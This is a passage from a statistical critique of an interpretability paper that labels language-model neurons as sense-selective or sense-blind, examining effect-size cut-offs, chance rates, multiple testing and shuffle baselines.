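For neurons that fire rarely, *d* is too strict. A neuron might have an activation of 3 in four of ten lending sentences and zero in the other six and in all ten riverside sentences. It fires only when the sense is "lender", perhaps because it responds to something narrower than the dictionary sense, such as mortgages. Its averages are 1.2 and 0 and its pooled standard deviation is 1.10, so its *d* is also 1.10. Raising the activation from 3 to 30 would not change *d*, because the difference in averages and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold. To pass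 a cut-off of 2, the neuron would have to fire in at least seven of the ten lending sentences.

A single extreme value can also hide a clear difference. If neuron 1's highest activation for sense A were 12.6 instead of 2.6, the gap between its averages would grow from 1.0 to 3.0. But the pooled standard deviation would rise to 3.33, and *d* would fall from 3.78 to 0.90, even though every activation for sense A would still be higher than every activation for sense B. A false difference is less of a concern, because with ten sentences per sense, one extreme value can't raise *d* above 0.45 if the other sentences show no difference.

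When the spread differs between the senses, pooling makes *d* depend on how many sentences each sense has, even if the neuron behaves the same way. Suppose the averages are 1.0 apart and the standard deviations are 0.2 for sense A and 2.0 for sense B. With equal numbers of sentences, *d* is 0.70. With five sentences for sense A and 15 for sense B it is 0.57, and with the numbers reversed it is 1.04. Lakens recommends Glass's delta in such cases, which divides by the standard deviation of only one group. According to the tutorial *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, that group is the comparison group in a trial, because the treatment may have changed the spread in the other. With two senses of a word there is no obvious comparison group, and the choice changes delta tenfold here, from 5.0 with sense A's standard deviation to 0.5 with sense B's.

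Finally, *d* compares only averages. If a neuron's activation is always about 1 when "bank" means a lender, but is 0 or 2 equally often when it means a riverside, its *d* is about zero and it could be classed as not distinguishing the senses.

In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) tested Cohen's *d* on skewed data by simulating pairs of samples with 10 to 1,000 values each. One sample always came from a normal distribution, and they varied the average, spread and skewness of the other. Cohen's *d* had little bias in any scenario, and its confidence intervals were accurate. The results show that *d* estimates the standardised gap between averages well, but not whether that gap is worth measuring. Perugini and colleagues recommend plotting the data first and, where the shapes differ, also reporting how much the two distributions overlap. Their skewed samples came from a smooth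 curve with a single peak, so the results may not apply to neurons whose activation is zero in most sentences.

Of these problems, only the nearly silent neurons make selective neurons look more common than they are. Rare firing and extreme values mostly make them look less common, which biases the results towards Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion that few neurons distinguish senses. Nobody has reported how often each problem occurs in their data, but the activations used to compute the SSI would be enough to find out.

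### Raw differences and rankings

The simplest alternative is to skip the division and use the raw gap between the averages. This excludes neurons that barely activate, because their gaps are small, but neurons with large activations dominate. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the typical differences between activations grow with depth, so a single cut-off on the raw gap would favour the later layers.

Other measures use only the order of the activations. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the share of all A–B sentence pairs in which the sense-A sentence has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. For average precision, one sorts all the sentences from highest to lowest activation and, for each sense-A sentence, computes the share of sentences up to and including it that belong to sense A. Average precision is the mean of these shares.

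| | Raw gap | *d* | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.0 | 3.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neuron 1 with one extreme value | 3.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The extreme value doesn't affect either ranking measure. But both measures reach their maximum of 1 whether a neuron's two groups are barely separated or far apart, so they don't solve the problem of nearly silent neurons. With five sentences per sense, many neurons could also reach 1 by chance.

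The AUC seems the best measure to use alongside *d*. It equals the probability described above, but without the assumption that the data are normal, and a large disagreement between the two would be a good reason to look at the activations. Average precision has the drawback that its chance level depends on the proportion of sentences that belong to sense A. A neuron that ranks the sentences at random scores about 0.5 if half of them belong to sense A, but about 0.09 if one in eleven does.

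### An earlier search using average precision

Suau and colleagues scored each unit by its average precision in picking out the sentences for a concept. They considered a concept "acquired" if at least one unit in the model scored above a threshold. The units included neurons in the sense used here and the outputs of other parts of each layer. GPT-2 large has 414,720 of these units.

They used two kinds of comparison. For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive sentences contained a word in one WordNet sense, and the negative sentences did not contain the word. For the other 297, the "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences contained the same word in a different sense. Only the homograph comparison tests word sense, because a neuron that fires at every "bank" could do well when the negative sentences don't contain "bank".

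| Model | Homograph concepts with a unit at 0.985 or above (of 297) | Sense concepts with a unit at 0.997 or above (of 1,344) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-2 large | 10 | 202 |
| BERT base | 17 | 14 |
| BERT large | 17 | 101 |
| RoBERTa large | 15 | 197 |

Larger models had far more units that detected a word in one of its senses against text without that word, but few or no additional units that distinguished two senses of the same word. This result, from a different method and much more text, fits Ait Hou and Hwa's claim that single neurons follow word form more than meaning. The location of the units also supports the claim. At a threshold of 0.95, most of GPT-2 large's units for sense concepts were in the early layers, while its units for homographs were spread across the model, with few in the first layers. Separating two senses requires context, which attention has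 to bring in first.

Suau and colleagues chose the thresholds at which the share of acquired concepts best matched the models' scores on standard language benchmarks, so the thresholds have little to do with word senses. For balanced groups of normally distributed data, an average precision of 0.985 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 3, which is considerably higher than an SSI of 2. In their list of scores for GPT-2 large, lowering the threshold from 0.985 to 0.90 raises the number of homographs that pass from 10 to 56. The best unit for "lead" (the metal versus an advantage in a race) scored 0.99, the best for "bank" 0.90 and the best for "market" 0.52.

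Some of the low scores are probably due to the data. The best of the 414,720 units for "surprise" scored only 0.29. It should do at least as well as chance, so sentences for the target sense must have made up less than about 29% of the total. With such an imbalance, even a fairly good unit has a modest average precision, which makes scores for different words hard to compare. Suau and colleagues listed each pair of senses in only one direction, so a unit that fires for the other sense would score badly even though its SSI would be high. They also describe their sentences as weakly annotated, with inconsistencies in the source.

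Even so, these results differ greatly from Ait Hou and Hwa's. An SSI of 2 corresponds to an average precision of about 0.92 in balanced, normal data. In GPT-2 large, 253 of the 297 homographs had no unit that reached that level. Ait Hou and Hwa's figure of 0.8% for the smallest GPT-2 amounts to nearly 300 neurons for a given word. The two studies used different words, and Suau and colleagues took each unit's maximum over the sentence, so the numbers need not agree. But a gap this wide suggests that some of the 300 neurons pass by chance, because each was tested on only about ten sentences per sense.

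Suau and colleagues also forced a concept's best units to be active while GPT-2 large wrote text. With 100 units for the metal "lead", the model wrote about nickel, zinc and copper. With 50 units for the racing sense, it wrote about a competitor who starts at the front and reaches the podium. These two published examples show that the units affect the topic of the text. But the units were chosen using the easier comparison with sentences that lack the word, so they may not separate the two senses of "lead" when the word is present.

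### Sparse probing

Suau and colleagues suggested that homographs might need sets of units instead of single ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing, a way to find such sets. They train a classifier that uses at most *k* neurons, measure its accuracy on sentences it has not seen, and repeat this for different values of *k*. With *k* = 1, the method finds the best single neuron for a property. They applied it to over 100 properties of text, such as language or part of speech, in seven Pythia models.

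Neurons can be informative together even if their individual effect sizes are small. Suppose one neuron's activation depends on both the sense and sentence length, and another's depends on length alone. The second neuron has a *d* of zero, yet subtracting its activation from the first's leaves a value that depends only on the sense. Computing *d* one neuron at a time can't reveal this. Sparse probing could in principle, but to save time, Gurnee and colleagues first keep only the neurons with the largest difference between averages, which might well discard the second neuron.

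They also report precision and recall separately, which *d* merges into one number. For example, one neuron might fire in all ten lending sentences and five of the ten riverside sentences, while another fires in five lending sentences and no riverside ones. If each neuron fires equally strongly every time, both have a *d* of 1.34. The first has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, which suggests that it responds to something broader than the sense. The second has a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%, so it probably responds to something narrower.

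A neuron that scores almost perfectly on the chosen sentences may also respond to unrelated text elsewhere. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* includes a search for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", but don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but in a much larger sample of text they also fired for many different unrelated phrases. One fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Summing the activations of three neurons that fired for "social security" separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, because the neurons had different unrelated triggers.

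Another neuron fired at the programming keyword "return" only if the code was in the language Go. Comparing "return" in Go with "return" in other languages would give it a very large *d*. It would also have a large *d* for many other words in Go code, because it is what Gurnee and colleagues call a context neuron, which fires throughout text of a particular kind.

Sparse probing is hard to use on SemCor's words because there is so little text for each. With 20 sentences and thousands of neurons per layer, some pair of neurons will almost certainly separate the two senses perfectly by chance, and few sentences remain to test the pair on. Cohen's *d* needs no training and takes seconds to compute, so it is a reasonable way to screen neurons when text is scarce. When there are hundreds of sentences per sense, as for "crane" or "java" in CoarseWSD-20, sparse probing can also find neurons that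 distinguish the senses only in combination.

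## Labelling neurons sense-selective or sense-blind

An SSI can be any number from zero upwards, so choosing which neurons to count or disable requires cut-offs. For a given word, Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron *sense-selective* if its SSI is above 2, and *sense-blind* if its SSI is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. A neuron that meets neither condition gets no label.

The sense-blind label needs a minimum activation because a neuron that is inactive at a word also shows no difference between the word's senses. For example, a neuron that fires only in Go code probably has an activation close to zero at every "bank", whether the sentence is about loans or rivers. Without a minimum, it could easily be labelled as responding to "bank" regardless of meaning.

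The median is a fairly weak filter, though. Ait Hou and Hwa don't specify which median the rule uses. In their overlap comparison, a neuron is active if the absolute value of its activation is above the median for that sentence. If the label uses the same definition, half of a layer's neurons count as active in every sentence, however few of them fire. Using the absolute value also counts some switched-off neurons as active. In GPT-2, the output of a switched-off neuron can be as low as −0.17, which may well be further from zero than most of the layer's activations. A stricter filter would compare a neuron's activation at the word with its own highest activations in a large sample of text.

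The median also means that at most about half the neurons can be sense-blind, since a sense-blind neuron must be above it. Usually fewer than 1% are selective, so for any one word, roughly half the neurons or more have no label.

### Cohen's conventions for small and large effects

Neither cut-off matches the standard conventions for a large and a small Cohen's *d*, although Ait Hou and Hwa justify them that way. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) gives 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Cohen meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, a small effect to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small is below it. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, these are gaps of 3, 7.5 and 12 points, while an SSI of 2 would be a gap of 30.

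In *New Effect Size Rules of Thumb*, Sawilowsky (2009) added "very small" (0.01), "very large" (1.2) and "huge" (2.0) to the scale. He wanted researchers who simulate statistical tests to cover the full range of effects that occur in practice. Effects as large as 2.0 had occurred in research on mentoring in schools, and he complained that one team had deleted such results as outliers.

The cut-off is therefore Sawilowsky's "huge" for sense-selective neurons and Cohen's "medium" for sense-blind neurons. Each is 2.5 times the conventional value it is supposed to represent. The three neurons worked through by hand in the previous section show the difference.

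| | SSI | Label | On Cohen's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3.78 | Sense-selective | Far above large |
| Neuron 2 | 0.76 | None | Just short of large |
| Neuron 3 | 0.38 | Sense-blind | Between small and medium |

Neuron 3 averages more than 2 for both senses. This is very likely above the median, because most of GPT-2's neurons are close to zero at any one token. Hedges's correction would not change any of the labels.

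A strict cut-off for selectivity is reasonable, but Cohen's values don't justify choosing 0.8 for neurons. He set them subjectively, to help psychologists work out how many participants a study needs. With ten sentences per sense, about 9% of neurons would exceed 0.8 by chance even if none distinguished the senses.

The loose cut-off for sense-blindness is harder to defend. Weak preferences can add up, as with neuron 2, and twenty independent neurons with an SSI of 0.45 would together reach a *d* of 2. Since such a neuron might help tell the senses apart, "no more than a medium difference" would be a more accurate label than "blind".

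The cut-off for sense-selective neurons is stricter than Cohen's conventions and the cut-off for sense-blind neurons is looser, so fewer neurons count as selective and more count as blind. Both differences favour the paper's thesis that most neurons follow the word form.

### How many neurons are selective

Ait Hou and Hwa report the share of selective neurons layer by layer for four models. One of them, ELECTRA, processes the whole sentence at once, as BERT does. GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2, has 24 layers, but they list only the first twelve. Layer numbers start at 0.

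| Model | Neurons per layer | Lowest share | Highest share | Average | Average number per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 0.72% (layers 4 and 11) | 0.88% (layer 0) | 0.78% | 24 |
| BERT | 3,072 | 0.60% (layer 7) | 0.88% (layer 10) | 0.69% | 21 |
| ELECTRA | 3,072 | 0.49% (layer 11) | 0.83% (layer 5) | 0.67% | 20 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,096 | 0.68% (layer 8) | 0.85% (layer 3) | 0.74% | 30 |

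The shares hardly vary with depth in GPT-2, which is odd because distinguishing senses requires context. One would expect few selective neurons in the first layers, as Suau and colleagues found in GPT-2 large. Ait Hou and Hwa's measure of how much the shared word contributes to overlap falls by more than half between GPT-2's first and last layers, yet the share of selective neurons also falls slightly. The shares would be this flat if many neurons were labelled selective for reasons that have little to do with depth, such as chance.

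The paper states that fewer than 1% of neurons are selective in every layer of every model, but it reports a share of 1.80% for layer 0 of Pythia-1B. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute this high share to the model's larger feed-forward blocks, which have 8,192 neurons each. But a percentage already accounts for block size, and GPT-2 Medium has a lower share in layer 0 than GPT-2 despite its larger blocks.

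Differences in word form are a more likely explanation. GPT-2 passes the output of each layer's attention block to its feed-forward block, whereas Pythia runs the two in parallel on the same input. Pythia's layer 0 feed-forward block therefore receives only the token's embedding, which contains no information from other words. A neuron in that block has the same activation at every "bank", so it cannot distinguish the word's senses. Its activations can differ only if the tokens do, as with "strike" and "struck" or "Bank" and "bank".

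If a word occurs as only two different tokens, all neurons in that layer that respond differently to them have the same SSI, because *d* doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two fixed values. If all ten sentences for one sense contain "strike" and seven to nine of the ten for the other contain "struck", the SSI is above 2 for practically all 8,192 neurons. Seven or eight such words among the 407 would be enough to produce the whole 1.80%.

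Nobody has tested this explanation, but recomputing the share with one written form per word would test it. Whatever the result, the selective neurons in Pythia's layer 0 can't be responding to sense because of how the model is designed. Differences in written form could also be adding to the counts in other layers and models.

### One neuron, one word

A neuron is sense-selective or sense-blind only for a particular word and pair of senses. A neuron that responds to finance could be selective for "bank" (a lender or a riverside) and "interest" (on a loan or in a hobby), but it would probably be inactive for both senses of "crane" and so get no label. A neuron that separates "star" the performer from "star" the celestial body may not separate two kinds of celestial body.

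The percentages by layer appear to be averages over words. GPT-2's average share comes to about 286 neurons across its twelve layers. If half of them prefer each sense, that makes about 143 per sense, which is close to the 142 that Ait Hou and Hwa disabled for each sense in one experiment.

At that rate, an average neuron in GPT-2 is selective for about 3 of the 407 words. The share of neurons that are selective for at least one word depends on how the labels are spread among the neurons, which is unknown. That share would be about 96% if the labels fell at random, but only about 6% if each selective neuron were selective for 50 words.

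Ait Hou and Hwa conclude from the low percentages that a very sparse subpopulation of neurons encodes sense information. The percentages support this for one word at a time, but they do not show that the same few neurons are selective for every word. Nearly every neuron in the model could still be selective for some word. Counting the words for which each neuron is selective would settle this and requires no new recordings.

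### Other cut-offs and fixed shares

The same cut-off on *d* can select very different shares of neurons in different tasks. *DPN-LE* (2026), a study of neurons related to personality traits, examined one layer in each of two models. For openness, 30% of the neurons in the LLaMA layer and 38% of those in the Qwen layer had an absolute *d* above 1.0. In the LLaMA layer, the share above 0.8 ranged from 21% for agreeableness to 41% for openness. A label that applies to a third of all neurons isn't much use for finding specialised ones, so a cut-off that is sensible in one task may need to be much higher in another.

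In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) empirically set a cut-off of 1.0. They kept the sign of *d* because they were looking for "safety neurons", which respond more to harmful queries than to harmless ones. They also accepted any neuron whose raw gap between averages was more than two standard deviations above the mean gap for its layer.

Liang and colleagues added *d* because a raw gap can come from a single query with an extreme activation. Their main text describes neurons that meet both conditions, but their formula includes neurons that meet either one, so a neuron with one extreme activation can still qualify on its raw gap alone. Requiring both conditions would be better for word senses and would also exclude nearly silent neurons.

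They used the labels to choose which weights to edit so that a model's safety training in English would carry over to other languages. In the smallest Llama model they tested, the edit reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 28.3% to 17.5%. When they instead chose neurons using the weights of a simple classifier trained to recognise harmful queries, the rate fell to 14.9%. The edit's success evidently didn't depend on the cut-off of 1.0 or on Cohen's *d*.

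A ranked list avoids the choice of a cut-off, but one still has to choose its length. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units, called features, out of many. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked such features by *d* and took the top 100, which were more active in step-by-step reasoning than in other text.

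Ma and colleagues treated the list only as a set of candidates. When they inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. To judge how strongly a feature reacted to the inserted words, they combined Cohen's published thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with significance tests. Their results are a good reason to treat a high *d* as a starting point for investigating what a unit responds to.

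Other researchers keep a fixed share of the neurons. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) takes the top 0.5% for each language and emotion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the top 0.1% for each task, ranked by an estimate of how much each neuron contributes. Related tasks had more neurons in common than unrelated ones at every share tested, but the difference fell from 5.4 times as much overlap at the top 0.05% to 1.4 times at the top 5%. Part of this decline is automatic, because any two long lists drawn from the same neurons will overlap.

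Ait Hou and Hwa also use a fixed share in one experiment, which predicts the senses of the CoarseWSD-20 nouns. They define the sense-selective neurons as the top 25% by selectivity. In GPT-2 that is 768 neurons per layer, 32 times as many as the 24 that typically pass an SSI of 2. The paper calls both groups sense-selective, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

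Counting the neurons that distinguish a word's senses requires a cut-off on the SSI itself. Taking a fixed share, such as the top 0.1%, selects the same number of neurons for every word, even when none distinguishes the senses. Suau and colleagues found no good unit for "surprise" in GPT-2 large, but the top 0.1% would still contain 415 units. Reporting "SSI above 2" is also clearer than reporting "a large effect", because readers who know Cohen's scale will take "large" to mean 0.8.

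For editing or disabling neurons, a ranked list of fixed length makes more sense. Disabling 200 neurons will usually do more damage than disabling 20, so a comparison between groups is fair only if they are the same size. Each sense should have its own list, ranked by signed *d*. Because the length is arbitrary, several lengths should be tried. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) disables parts of models to imitate language disorders. It compared lists from 0.5% to 10% of the units and settled on 2% after finding similar patterns across that range.

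Comparisons between models are the most difficult case. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sets its cut-off at a percentile of each model's scores, because the scores vary between models. This works for comparing where each model's top neurons are, or how well the same top percentage of neurons in each model predicts the sense. It can't show which model has a larger share of selective neurons, because the percentile fixes that share in advance.

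Applying the same SSI cut-off to every model can show whether the models differ in their number of selective neurons, provided that they all get the same sentences. Even then, the models' neurons may differ in how often they fire. Because *d* is too strict for neurons that fire rarely, a model whose neurons respond to narrower things than a dictionary sense would have fewer neurons labelled selective, even if it distinguished the senses just as well.

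## How the labels depend on the threshold and the number of sentences

A neuron with an SSI of 2.05 counts as sense-selective but one with 1.95 doesn't, so a slightly different cut-off or a different set of sentences would change some labels. Ait Hou and Hwa tried other cut-offs and concluded that their findings don't depend on the exact values. They don't report trying other sentences, though the choice of sentences is probably the bigger problem because a typical word has only about ten for each sense.

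### Moving the cut-offs

Ait Hou and Hwa report that lowering the selectivity cut-off from 2 to 1.5 roughly doubles the number of selective neurons, which still make up less than 2% of the total. For sense-blind neurons, they write that using a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.8 instead of 0.5 "shifts counts but preserves the functional split". The split is that a probe, a simple classifier, predicts the sense correctly more than 90% of the time from the selective neurons but no better than chance from the blind ones.

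Ait Hou and Hwa give few numbers for these claims. The appendix's list of contents includes threshold sensitivity, but they report the shares for each layer only at an SSI above 2 and give no counts for 1.5, 0.3 or 0.8. "Roughly doubles" could mean a factor of 1.7 or 2.4, and the exact figure would help considerably in estimating how many labels are due to chance.

They also point out that their main ordering, in which sentences that share a word have more similar activations than sentences that share a meaning, doesn't depend on the cut-offs. They compute that similarity from all the neurons in a layer, without using the SSI, so the cut-offs can't affect it and the ordering is no evidence that the labels are robust. The functional split is a better test, although it would probably appear at most cut-offs if the probe's test sentences also helped to choose the neurons.

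### How many neurons would pass by chance

Even if no neuron distinguished the senses of a word, the averages for the two groups of sentences would differ a little by chance, and a few neurons would have a high SSI. The chance rate is the share of neurons that would get a label in this case. One can calculate it by assuming that the sentences are independent and that each neuron's activations are normally distributed, with the same average and spread for both senses.

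Under these assumptions, the *t* statistic follows a known curve, the *t* distribution, whose shape depends only on the degrees of freedom. With *n* sentences for each sense, *t* equals *d* × √(*n*/2), and there are 2*n* − 2 degrees of freedom. For five sentences per sense:

1. A *d* of 2 corresponds to a *t* of 2 × √2.5, or 3.16.
2. There are 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom.
3. In a *t* distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, 1.3% of values lie above 3.16 or below −3.16. Both ends count, because the SSI ignores the sign.

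So 1.3% of neurons would count as selective although none distinguishes the senses. The same steps give the other chance rates.

| Sentences per sense | SSI above 2 | Same, as neurons in the smallest GPT-2 | SSI above 1.5 | SSI below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 492 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 7 | 0.28% | 104 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 11 | 0.35% | 72% |
| 15 | 0.0008% | 0.3 | 0.03% | 82% |

The chance rate for a selective label falls more than a thousandfold between 5 and 15 sentences per sense. One reason is that more sentences make the averages more accurate. Another is that they improve the estimate of the pooled standard deviation. With five sentences per sense, this estimate is sometimes far too small by chance, and dividing by it produces a very large *d*.

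### Whether chance explains the selective neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa found that 0.5% to 0.9% of the neurons in a layer are selective in the four models for which they give layer-by-layer results. Chance alone would produce a higher percentage for words with five sentences per sense, but almost none for words with ten. Chance could therefore explain their result if enough words have very few sentences, but the paper doesn't report how many do.

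If the number of sentences per sense were spread evenly from 5 to 15 across the words, and each word had the same number for both senses, the average chance rate would be about 0.22%, which is between a quarter and a half of the observed shares.

Chance could account for all the neurons that pass only if the number of sentences varied widely between words. For example, if half the words had 5 sentences per sense and the other half had 15, about 0.67% of neurons would pass by chance, which is close to what Ait Hou and Hwa observed. But 2.3% would then have an effect size above 1.5, and they report less than 2%.

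Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 only doubled the number of selective neurons. By chance alone, the number would grow 3.4 times with 5 sentences per sense and 12 times with 10. The smaller growth is also evidence against a pure chance explanation, because it means that there are more very high effect sizes than chance would produce. Some neurons therefore do respond differently to the two groups of sentences.

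The growth seems almost too slow. GPT-2's average share is 0.78% at the higher cut-off, and doubling would make it 1.56% at the lower one. If sentence counts are evenly spread, chance contributes 0.22% at the higher cut-off and 1.0% at the lower. Subtracting chance leaves about 0.56% at both cut-offs, which would mean that practically no neurons have a real effect between 1.5 and 2, although real effects of meaning would presumably come in all sizes. One possible explanation is differences in written form, such as "strike" and "struck", which can produce an SSI far above either cut-off.

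The true chance rates could also be lower, because many neurons fire rarely and are less likely to reach a high SSI by luck. With five sentences per sense, a neuron that fires in one sentence in ten, with the same strength each time and regardless of sense, would exceed an SSI of 2 only about 0.05% of the time, not 1.3%. But ten sentences that share documents may carry only as much information as five or six independent ones, which raises the chance rates.

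Chance probably accounts for a noticeable minority of the selective labels, mostly for words with few sentences. Plotting the share of selective neurons against the number of sentences would test this, since a chance effect should nearly disappear by ten sentences per sense. Ait Hou and Hwa say they released the SSI distribution for each word with their code, so this should be easy to check.

### Why "sense-blind" is the weaker label

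With ten sentences per sense, a neuron is unlikely to reach an SSI above 2 by chance, but a neuron that does distinguish the senses can easily have an SSI below 0.5. If its true *d* is 0.8, which is large on Cohen's scale, its measured SSI will be below 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

A confidence interval shows the problem for a single neuron. The standard error of *d*, with *n* and *m* sentences for the two senses, is approximately:

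standard error = √(1/*n* + 1/*m* + *d*² / (2(*n* + *m*)))

The standard error for a *d* of 0.5 with ten sentences per sense is 0.45. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −0.4 to 1.4. The neuron could therefore respond slightly more to the other sense, respond equally to both, or have an effect size well above what Cohen called large. The interval for a measured *d* of 2 is even wider, from about 0.9 to 3.1, but it stays well above zero.

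Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. To show that a difference is negligible, researchers use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, such as 0.5, and start by assuming that the true difference is at least that large in either direction, rather than assuming that it is zero. They reject this assumption only if the data are unlikely under it. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

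With ten sentences per sense, no neuron can pass this test. Even if a neuron's two averages were identical, the interval would run from about −0.74 to 0.74. A neuron with a measured *d* of exactly zero needs at least 22 sentences per sense to pass, and one that truly doesn't distinguish the senses would need about 70 to pass four times out of five. No sense in the SemCor set has more than 15, so no neuron could pass for any of the 407 words.

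For a single neuron, the label "sense-blind" means only that a few sentences showed no clear difference between senses. Most of the neurons with this label may well respond to the word form, as Ait Hou and Hwa believe.

Claims about neurons as a group need less text than claims about individual neurons, because random errors partly average out over thousands of neurons. With ten sentences per sense, 72% of active neurons should have an SSI below 0.5 if none distinguishes the senses. If their true values of *d* were instead normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, only 53% would have an SSI that low. Comparing the observed share with these two figures would show whether most neurons have small effects. Ait Hou and Hwa don't report that share for active neurons in general.

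With ten sentences per sense, 49% of neurons without any sense difference would have an effect size below the alternative blindness cut-off of 0.3, and 91% would have one below the alternative of 0.8. The phrase "shifts counts" could therefore mean that the number of neurons labelled blind nearly doubles between these two cut-offs.

### Why selected neurons look stronger than they are

Choosing neurons for their high SSI also favours neurons whose measured effect is larger than their true effect by chance in this set of sentences. A neuron with a true *d* of 1 has about a 4% chance of having a measured *d* above 2 with ten sentences per sense, and about a 12% chance with five.

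Most of the selected neurons can have a true effect below the threshold if moderate effects are much more common than strong ones. Suppose 10% of a model's neurons have a true *d* of 1, 0.1% have a true *d* of 3, and the rest have a true *d* of 0. With ten sentences per sense, about 0.53% of the neurons would have an estimated *d* above a threshold of 2, and three quarters of these would have a true *d* of 1.

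That total is within the range Ait Hou and Hwa observed. But with this mixture, lowering the cut-off to 1.5 would quadruple the number of selective neurons instead of doubling it, so the exaggeration in their data is probably smaller.

The usual remedy is to select the neurons using half of the sentences and measure their effect sizes on the other half, so that the chance variation that helped a neuron get selected doesn't inflate its measured effect size. Hedges's correction can't replace this split because it doesn't account for the selection.

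### Testing thousands of neurons at once

With ten sentences per sense, an SSI of 2 has a *p*-value of 0.0003, meaning that a neuron with no sense difference would reach it 3 times in 10,000. That would be convincing for one neuron chosen in advance, but the smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, so about 11 of them should reach it by chance for each word.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false label for a word below 5%, each neuron's *p*-value must be below 0.05 / 36,864, or about 1.4 in a million. This requires an SSI of 8.1 with 5 sentences per sense, 3.2 with 10 and 2.2 with 15.

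Few researchers would need to be that strict, because a list with 5% false entries is still useful for finding neurons to study further. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure aims for that share. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with 0.05 × *k* / 36,864. It then accepts every neuron up to the last position where the *p*-value is below that limit.

The chance rates are enough for a rough estimate of how many selective neurons are false positives. GPT-2 averages about 286 selective neurons per word. With ten sentences per sense, about 11 of these, or 4%, should be false positives. With five sentences per sense, chance alone predicts 492, so finding 286 would not be evidence that any of them distinguish the word's senses.

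Both procedures in effect raise the cut-off for words with fewer sentences. This makes more sense than using a cut-off of 2 for every word, although a minimum effect size is still useful when a word has hundreds of sentences.

Neurons in a layer are not independent, because they all read the same vector. A chance difference between the two groups of sentences can therefore raise the SSI of many neurons together. This doesn't change the average chance rate, but it makes the number of false labels for a single word unpredictable. One word might have thousands and the next ten almost none.

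### Shuffling the sense labels

Shuffling gives a chance rate without assuming normal activations or independent neurons:

1. Pool the sentences for both senses of a word.
2. Assign the sense labels to them at random, keeping the number for each sense the same.
3. Recompute every neuron's SSI and count how many are above 2.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the counts with the count for the real labels.

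Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so rare firing and the links between neurons affect the shuffled counts just as they affect the real count. The *p*-value is (the number of shuffles with a count at least as high as the real count + 1) / (the total number of shuffles + 1). With 20 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048.

Having few sentences also limits how small the *p*-value can be. There are only 252 ways to divide ten sentences into two groups of five, and each division has a mirror image, with the senses swapped, that gives the same SSI. Even if the real labels give the highest SSI, the *p*-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, far above the 1.4 in a million that Bonferroni requires. With ten sentences per sense, the lowest possible *p*-value is about 11 in a million, which is still too high.

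One way around this is to shuffle the labels of all 407 words at once, compute the average share of selective neurons, and repeat. The number of possible combinations is then practically unlimited, and the result is a chance rate to compare with the 0.78%. Ait Hou and Hwa don't report such a shuffle, and it seems the most useful single addition to their paper.

Shuffling sentences individually still treats them as independent. Sentences from the same document should be shuffled together, which leaves fewer possible arrangements. With three documents for each sense, there are only 20 arrangements, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.1.

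Shuffling also can't show whether a neuron responds to the sense or only to the topic.

### Comparing with an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings need comparisons of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found apparent responses in its brain because they did not correct for the number of tests.

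The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights, where some internal measurements correlated significantly (at the 5% level) with whether a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but it doesn't solve the problem found in a second experiment. Probes predicted sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much better than guessing, but they weren't distinguishably better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised versions. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

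One could make the same comparison for word senses by running a GPT-2 with random weights on the SemCor sentences and counting the neurons with an SSI above 2. Its attention would still mix in information from other words, and "strike" and "struck" would still enter as different vectors. If the untrained network had nearly as many selective neurons as the trained one, the label would depend little on training.

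Shuffling estimates how many neurons pass the threshold by chance. Neurons in an untrained network can also pass because sentences about loans and sentences about rivers contain different words. Subtracting the number that pass in the untrained network from the number that pass in the trained one gives a better estimate of how many neurons learned to separate the two groups, though it would still include neurons that learned to recognise topics.

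### Repeating the measurement

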